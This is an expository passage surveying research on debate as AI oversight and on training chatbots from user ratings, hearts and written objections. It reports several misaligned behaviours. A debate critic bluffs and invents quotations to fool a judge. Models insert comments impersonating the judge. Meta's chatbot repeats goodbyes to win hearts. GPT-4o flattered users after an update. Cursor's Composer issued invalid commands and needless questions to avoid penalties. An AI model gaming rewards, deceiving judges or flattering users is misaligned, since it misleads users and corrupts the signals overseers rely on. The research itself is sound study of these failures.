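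*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses debate for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as both generator and critic. The generator writes a solution, and the critic reads it and argues that it is wrong. An LLM judge, a weaker model that stays fixed during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

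A comparison model trained with the same judge but no critic soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained with an answer key. It also stayed near its peak. This matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

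The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It mostly pointed to steps that the generator really had skipped, or quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, the critic became much less honest, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the generator of misreading the question. Letting the generator reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

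Critiques also had to be short. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which training made the generator more accurate but taught the critic to fool the judge with spurious objections.

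Kenton and colleagues tried to train the critic to be honest by rewarding it, based on an answer key, for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although another version of it had learned to recognize correct solutions well. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

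In the earliest experiments with people, short debates about a text didn't make judges more accurate. Debate did better when debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but then it may have helped mainly by supplying missing information. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the stronger model improved.

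Elasky and colleagues tested debate with no hidden information. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw only the first model's defense of its solution. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

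| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater's own success rate | Judge's own success rate | Gain from debate in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

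Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. Qwen3.5-35B didn't help Qwen3-4B judge, even though it solved many more problems. In the two pairings with no clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this recognition, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic's input. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

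Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced nearly all of this benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. By contrast, a reply did help in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the critic had learned to bluff and the judge was deliberately weak. A reply is probably more useful when the objection may be dishonest.

People seem to benefit too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges in total. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposing statements over three rounds. Debate raised the judges' accuracy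 from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

An accuracy of 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy also rose on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

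The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop may be due to chance. These models already answered most questions correctly, which left them less room to improve than the human judges had. But in most settings, including ones where the researchers had models simulate mistaken beliefs, debate produced no gains comparable to those for people.

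Some panels discussed the question before deciding. When the members were similar, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect ones, even when the correct minority had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. An organization that asked several copies of one model to review a decision could therefore end up with more agreement on a wrong answer.

### Using the arguments

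None of these experiments shows that a refused applicant could use such a system to win her case. Freedman and colleagues planned to test theirs with people but hadn't yet done so, and Yin and colleagues used only artificial networks. The number of statements alone could be a problem. If every statement gets one supporter and one attacker, two levels of argument make 7 statements and five levels make 63. Freedman and colleagues suggest showing people only the arguments that affect the verdict most. That would save time, but an applicant might know something that undermines an argument the program had ranked as minor.

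Carro and colleagues tested debate with people, but their participants chose between arguments that AI models had written. The participants had no stake in the outcome and didn't have to make a case of their own.

A model trained through debate may have no arguments to show. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the debate took place during training, the model's private reasoning was hidden from the judge, and the judge voted only on the final answer, so a model could win with a right answer and bad reasons. Once such a model is in use, a person who disputes its answer can only argue with it in the chat window, unless the company also runs a critic there and shows the critic's objections.

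### When the dispute is about values

Suppose the applicant and the lender agree about her income and debts. She thinks adults should be free to take on a heavy loan, and the lender thinks it shouldn't lend to people who would struggle to repay. Freedman and colleagues' prompt asks the model to score an argument partly for accuracy and truthfulness, but those criteria make little sense for either position.

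The weights in Yin and colleagues' framework fit this dispute better. The lender gives the argument about debt a weight of 1 and the applicant gives it 1/3, so the lender's result is 0.4 and hers is 0.6. Both results follow correctly from the same arguments. The calculation is useful for showing exactly where the two sides disagree, but it can't settle whose weight should count. Dignum and colleagues let applicants argue that a decision is unfair, but the strength of that argument depends on the institution's rules and the context, so an applicant could lose because of the policy she is objecting to.

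Disagreements about values pose a deeper problem for debate, because an honest critic wins by pointing to a false step, and these disagreements may not contain one. Kenton and colleagues, whose evidence that debate works comes entirely from mathematics, warn that on subjective questions an LLM judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments.

### Who should referee

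Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee challenges to their own decisions, because such challenges are arguments about facts and norms. Freedman and colleagues' tests of argumentative language models illustrate the problem, because the same model wrote the arguments, scored them and often set the opening score for the claim. If the applicant added an argument and the model scored it at 0.1, she would lose because of the same judgment she was contesting. Their method guarantees that a new argument on her side can't weaken her claim, but the model can still score that argument too low to change the verdict.

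The design allows one model to write the arguments and another to score them, but the second model may miss the same errors as the first. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and policy have similar architectures and training data. The same concern would apply to an AI that reviews appeals if it came from the same model family as the system being challenged.

A human reviewer could set the disputed scores and leave only the arithmetic to the program. She would then decide how much the applicant's bank statement proves, and she could see how that judgment led to the result. According to Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, whom Diakopoulos cites, staff who handle such challenges need access to the reasons that are supposed to justify the decision, and the authority to act on them. To help the applicant, a loan officer needs to be able to change the scores as well as read the arguments.

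## User ratings as a reward signal

Most chatbots let users rate an answer, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies don't have to reply to this feedback, but they train models on it. A rating can therefore affect the answers other people get, which arguing with the chatbot normally can't do.

Unlike annotators in ordinary RLHF, who often work under written guidelines, users see only one answer, follow no guidelines and mostly don't rate it. But their ratings are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they come from the people the product is for.

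### From a heart to a reward

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press on a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of the chatbot to get more of these reactions.

They first had to choose which rating to use. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. These are only correlations, since people who like the product probably both click hearts and come back. Choosing the heart also meant the new reward did not use the thumbs-down, the rating closest to a complaint.

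Next, they trained a classifier to predict hearts. Users give them to only about 0.1 percent of messages, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10 percent had one. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's response and a label y, which is 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. The zeros therefore include users who spotted a mistake, users who were happy but didn't bother to react, and users who didn't know they could. The classifier outputs a probability p, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

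$$-\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

If the classifier can't tell a group of messages apart, the loss is lowest when p equals the share of those messages that got a heart. On new conversations, the classifier scored a message with a heart above one without in about 85 percent of pairs.

The labels come from separate conversations, so a heart may reflect the user's mood or the topic more than the answer. To test whether a classifier can learn from such labels, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons and kept one answer from each pair. The resulting model was only about 3 percent less accurate at ranking answers. This is encouraging, but the test's labels came from people who had compared two answers, so they were probably more informative than hearts.

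Finally, the researchers trained the chatbot itself, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with the usual KL penalty. There were three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love, and each scored answers to its own set of prompts. Leaving out the penalty, the objective was roughly

$$0.7\,\mathbb{E}_{D_H}[r_H] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}[r_S] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{D_L}[r_L]$$

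where each term is the average reward on one set of prompts, and the weight w on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Because the prompts were separate, a cheerful but useless answer to a Love prompt lost nothing on the helpfulness score. Only the training on the other prompts discouraged it. Han and colleagues suggest that a later version could reward Love only when the same answer also scores well for helpfulness.

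### What the chatbot learned

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
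| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is clear, but the smaller one could be anywhere from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages. That range assumes every message is independent. One person can send many messages, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often add a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. With the highest Love weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still talking. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

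The classifier had looked very reliable before this training because, for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore propose using it, along with other checks, to block updates that users would like less. But Meta hadn't trained those ten versions to score well on it. When Meta did train for a higher score, the average score rose by 18 and 33 percent, while hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 percent. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect this gap when a model starts to exploit its reward.

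The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which is the more serious problem for anyone disputing a fact. Users did give hearts to answers they believed were correct, but the classifier mostly picked up tone. It also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people rarely like being refused.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale, with about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

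A small example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' thumbs scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs make up 30 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69. At 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer. (OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

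OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model's replies flattered users, and they also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

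OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the general tests of behaviour looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial with a small number of users, which went well. Such trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to please the users who give ratings would tend to look like an improvement.

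OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. So the episode is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a major product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. User feedback also helped alert the company after the release, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether this feedback was clicks or written complaints.

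OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when trial users like the model, and to add tests for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. None of the promised changes concerned people who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

### When users like a harmful answer

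People can object only to harm they notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a user's claim of being persecuted or scripting a message to a partner. Users gave a thumbs-up to a higher share of these conversations than of rated conversations overall.

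The same was true where a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But where users had acted or made judgments against their own values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Those users had often expressed regret, whereas most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it.

Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so the study can't show that people would have preferred the harmful answer to a better one. A reward model also needn't match users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test one that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it neither favoured nor discouraged harmful answers by much.

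### Learning from live use in 2026

Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role in training, although companies now also generate training data from written principles. Some developers no longer rely on users to click a rating. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on how programmers respond to it. Daily Dose of DS, a teaching site, dates this description to March 2026.

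The company collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, the company releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as people type, went through a similar loop in 1.5 to 2 hours. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mainly learned to leave out suggestions they would have rejected.

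Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases.

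Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users want to get something done and won't put up with them. This is plausible for programming, where a bad edit often fails within the hour. But if a chatbot misleads someone about a fare rule, they may find out weeks later, and the schoolteacher isn't a user.

### A thumbs-down as a challenge

A user who clicks thumbs-down may have a serious objection, but the company learns very little about it because the click gives no reason. The answer may have been false, too long, offensive or merely unwelcome. Some products also ask for a category or a comment, and written objections can convey much more, but many users leave only the click. The click is also anonymous in practice. Even if the company stores the user's account with it, nobody needs to know who she is to add a negative label to a training set,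 and the researchers at Meta worked with de-identified conversations.

Users seem to sense these limits. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features, and most of the rest gave no indication of what would happen to it. The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to report invented problems through a prototype. The thumbs buttons were an obvious choice for an unhelpful answer, but when the problem seemed more serious, some people skipped them and looked for a way to report it or reach customer support.

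The participants also disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the answer they had just seen or to the whole feature. The study included only 13 people, all customers of one company, so it can't show how common these reactions are, but it does show that the button's meaning isn't obvious. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate option for reporting a problem and, if possible, a link to customer support. They also suggest assuring people that the company takes their feedback seriously, even though it probably won't contact them individually.

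Very few users rate AI outputs. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the programmers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. An automated classifier detected displeasure in their messages in about 7 percent of turns, so most of the dissatisfaction never became a rating. Nam and colleagues also caution that users can be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

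### How a correct complaint is outvoted

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells 1,000 customers that they can claim a discount after their flight, which is false. Of these, 900 never try to claim it and are pleased with the answer. The other 100 try, and discover the mistake. If 5 percent of each group rate the answer, it gets 45 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down. A classifier trained on these ratings minimizes

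$$-45\log p - 5\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 45/50 = 0.9.

Suppose the chatbot had correctly told them that they had to apply before flying. Some would have been disappointed, and the answer might have got 30 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, for a score of 0.6. Training on these scores makes the false answer more likely, even though all five complaints about it were correct and none of the 45 satisfied raters had checked it.

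The false answer would score below 0.6 only if more than 30 of the 100 misled customers clicked thumbs-down, over six times the usual rate, and they would have to return to an old conversation to do so. Giving more weight to each thumbs-down wouldn't help, because the truthful answer has four times as many thumbs-downs. An employee could settle the matter by looking up the fare rule, but a training process that only averages clicks doesn't include that check.

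*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that ratings from malicious users can alter a model for everyone who uses it.

### Counting agreement between opposed groups

Ratings can be combined in ways other than averaging. In Community Notes, on the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach researchers call bridging.

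The core of the system predicts the rating that person u will give to note n. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the formula:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how much more or less generous this person is than others. The factors f_u and f_n place the person and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is i_n, the remaining helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. The system estimates the factors from the pattern of past ratings, without being given anyone's viewpoint.

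The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports settings that penalize i_u and i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors, so the system attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. A note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

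Suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the viewpoint scale and 10 are at −1. All are equally generous, μ is 0.2, and the penalties are ignored for now. The first group loves a partisan note that the second rejects, and both groups mostly like another note.

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Plain average | Score i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Note that both sides like | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

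A plain average ranks the partisan note first. The formula assigns it a viewpoint factor of 0.5 to account for its ratings, which leaves a score of only 0.30, so X wouldn't show it. Ten people have blocked a note that ninety supported, because the ten reliably see things differently from the ninety.

The penalty on i_n also keeps a few early ratings from deciding the outcome. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that it works as if every note started with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With k real ratings, a note whose score would eventually settle at 0.60 has a score of about

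$$0.60 \times \frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

It reaches 0.40 only at 18 ratings. This makes it harder for a small coordinated group to push a note through, but it also delays good notes. The study found that a third of the about 530,000 undecided notes that had met every other core requirement needed only more ratings of the same quality.

Bridging protects a minority only if its members disagree with the majority in a consistent way. The 100 misled airline customers have nothing in common except a bad experience with one fare rule. If they are split evenly between the two sides, each side gives the false answer an average of 0.9, and the answer scores 0.7, well above the threshold. X uses a single scale of viewpoints to avoid overfitting, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out. A group whose disagreement doesn't follow that scale may have little effect on the score.

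### Training on bridged ratings

Li and colleagues propose using the note score as a reward, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft note. The system would calculate the draft's expected i_n from these simulated ratings and train a language model to increase it. A draft that one side liked and the other disliked would receive a low reward.

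They also foresee two ways this could go wrong. A model might learn to write notes that are inaccurate but persuade everyone, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Or it might settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding originality.

X now uses a version of the Grok language model with extra training on what Community Notes raters had previously found helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system that includes this model in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They don't specify the reward, so it may differ from the one that Li and colleagues proposed. In June 2026, the system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X showed as helpful, while using only 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings.

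Human raters still decide which notes appear, but other models determine which notes they get to rate. One predicts which posts are worth a note, and others reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. Another can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but a correct note that the first few raters dislike may be deleted before other raters can support it.

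Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, speed and views, and do not independently check whether the notes are true. They cite an earlier study that found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before X admitted AI writers. They show that a model can learn to write notes that people on both sides approve of, but not whether it has also learned to win approval for inaccurate notes.

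## Written objections as training data

Unlike a thumbs-down, a written objection such as "you have to apply before the flight, not after" identifies the mistake and may supply the correction. Users often write such objections. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model classify messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 27 percent of messages, the user tried again with some feedback on the previous answer, while about 1 percent expressed praise or satisfaction.

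The extra detail in written objections is useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good answers and asked two models to revise them. The table shows how often each model fixed the error. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample.

| Feedback the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
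| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For such a correction to reach the next user, the company has to train the model on the objection.

### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Models can often improve an answer after reading the user's reply to it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues use this ability to train a model to give the better answer before anyone complains (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026).

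Their method needs the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). The model first calculates how probable each token of its answer was, given x. It then calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again, with o added to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

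Here y_<i is the part of the answer before token i. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The model doesn't generate a new answer, and nobody has to score the original one.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the first four tokens might look like this:

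| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability with the complaint in view | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have ended after "YES". The word "is" isn't penalized, since it is still the natural word after "water". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making the comma less likely makes other continuations more likely, including stopping after "YES". Training on a single bad score for the whole answer would have discouraged "YES" as much as the comma.

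On average, these updates have the same effect as minimizing the KL divergence between the model's predictions without and with the complaint:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

During each update, the predictions the model makes with the complaint in its input are the fixed target. Researchers call this self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a "student" model learns to match a stronger "teacher", but here the teacher is the same model with more information.

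Many follow-ups aren't objections. When a simulated user requested an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the exchange. When the user instead asked for a more formal version of the email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of user feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 exchanges, each with an answer and the user's reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the trained models were learning from objections to other models' mistakes, which makes the method only approximate.

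| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

Qwen3-4B had the only clear fall, from 9.0 to 7.8 in maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to interpret what users mean. Two versions of Olmo 3 7B also improved, but by no more than 1.8 points.

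The largest gains were on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which LLM judges scored. No model gained more than 1.3 points on two more objective tests, IFEval, which programs can check, and MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. Imitating GPT-4 doesn't explain the gains, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on GPT-4's answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The model still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but by less, and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

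None of these benchmarks tests whether a model stopped making the particular mistakes users complained about. A user whose objection was one of the 50,000 could still get the same wrong answer from the trained model.

### Which objections teach most

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares kinds of feedback on maths problems. A larger model commented on the work of a small one, Qwen3-1.7B, which learned from the comments by self-distillation. The small model's accuracy peaked at 35.8 percent when the comments followed its own steps and changed only the faulty ones, and at 30.6 percent when the feedback was a complete correct solution. Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong scores reached 19.7 percent.

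A complete solution usually differs from the model's answer in wording and approach, even where the model was right, so training on complete solutions discouraged correct steps along with wrong ones. Writing only "this step is correct" in a comment had a similar effect, because the model confidently predicts its own wording only if the comment repeats it.

The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose each method's best result on those same problems, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the explanation suggests that a user who quotes the sentence containing the error and corrects it gives a more useful signal than one who pastes in a different answer. However, the commenting model had a correct solution to work from, which a user with a complaint often lacks.

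### Training on the comment or on a rewrite

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the comment in the prompt during training. Each example contains a question x, an answer y and a comment c on the answer. The model learns to produce the answer from the question and the comment, which gives

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

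When the prompt includes a comment, the model writes the kind of answer that would receive that comment. To get good answers, the developer puts praise such as "correct and clear" before each question. The trained model answered 68.5 percent of 500 maths problems correctly when the prompt included praise, and 17.1 percent when it included harsh criticism.

Luo and colleagues' method uses a complaint in the opposite way from Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation. If the prompt contains "I said YES or NO only", the self-distillation model should answer "YES", whereas Luo and colleagues' model should write too much, because long answers draw that complaint.

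In Luo and colleagues' experiments, training a model on its own answers and written comments about them worked about as well as reinforcement learning from numerical scores. The model averaged 38.7 percent on five maths tests with comments and 38.4 percent with scores. GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower when it imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers. Asking the trained model for answers that would earn praise for being concise made its answers shorter and shorter, and training became unstable.

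Another option is to have the model rewrite its answer in response to the objection, then train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Jin and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0 percent of the time, up from 32.5 percent before training. Training on rewrites made without the objection raised the figure only to 46.3 percent.

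Users didn't need to know the right answer for their objections to be useful in training. In a test on maths problems, simulated users only pointed out where something seemed wrong. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

Rewriting an old answer takes more work than rescoring it, and it can introduce new mistakes. But developers can check a rewrite before using it, and Jin and colleagues found this check essential. When a reward model filtered out poor examples, scores rose by 23.4 and 17.7 points on two sets of tests, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without the filter.

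Sometimes users correct the output themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers eventually left in place of its suggestions. The share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Programmers have to make the code work, so their final version is usually a good target. But an airline customer may know that a chatbot's answer was wrong without knowing the fare rules well enough to write a better one.

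### Is real feedback too noisy?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that objections from real users had mixed effects. They used GPT-4o mini to produce better answers for conversations in which a user had objected, giving it either the original request alone or the objection as well. They then fine-tuned two older open models on these answers. The table shows their results with WildChat data.

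| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Answers written from the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Answers that also used the objection | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training with the objections improved results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. Training with data from a second collection of conversations also worsened results on WildBench and brought little or no gain on MT-Bench.

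Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model follow clear, detailed instructions less closely. They also found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for answering inappropriate requests.

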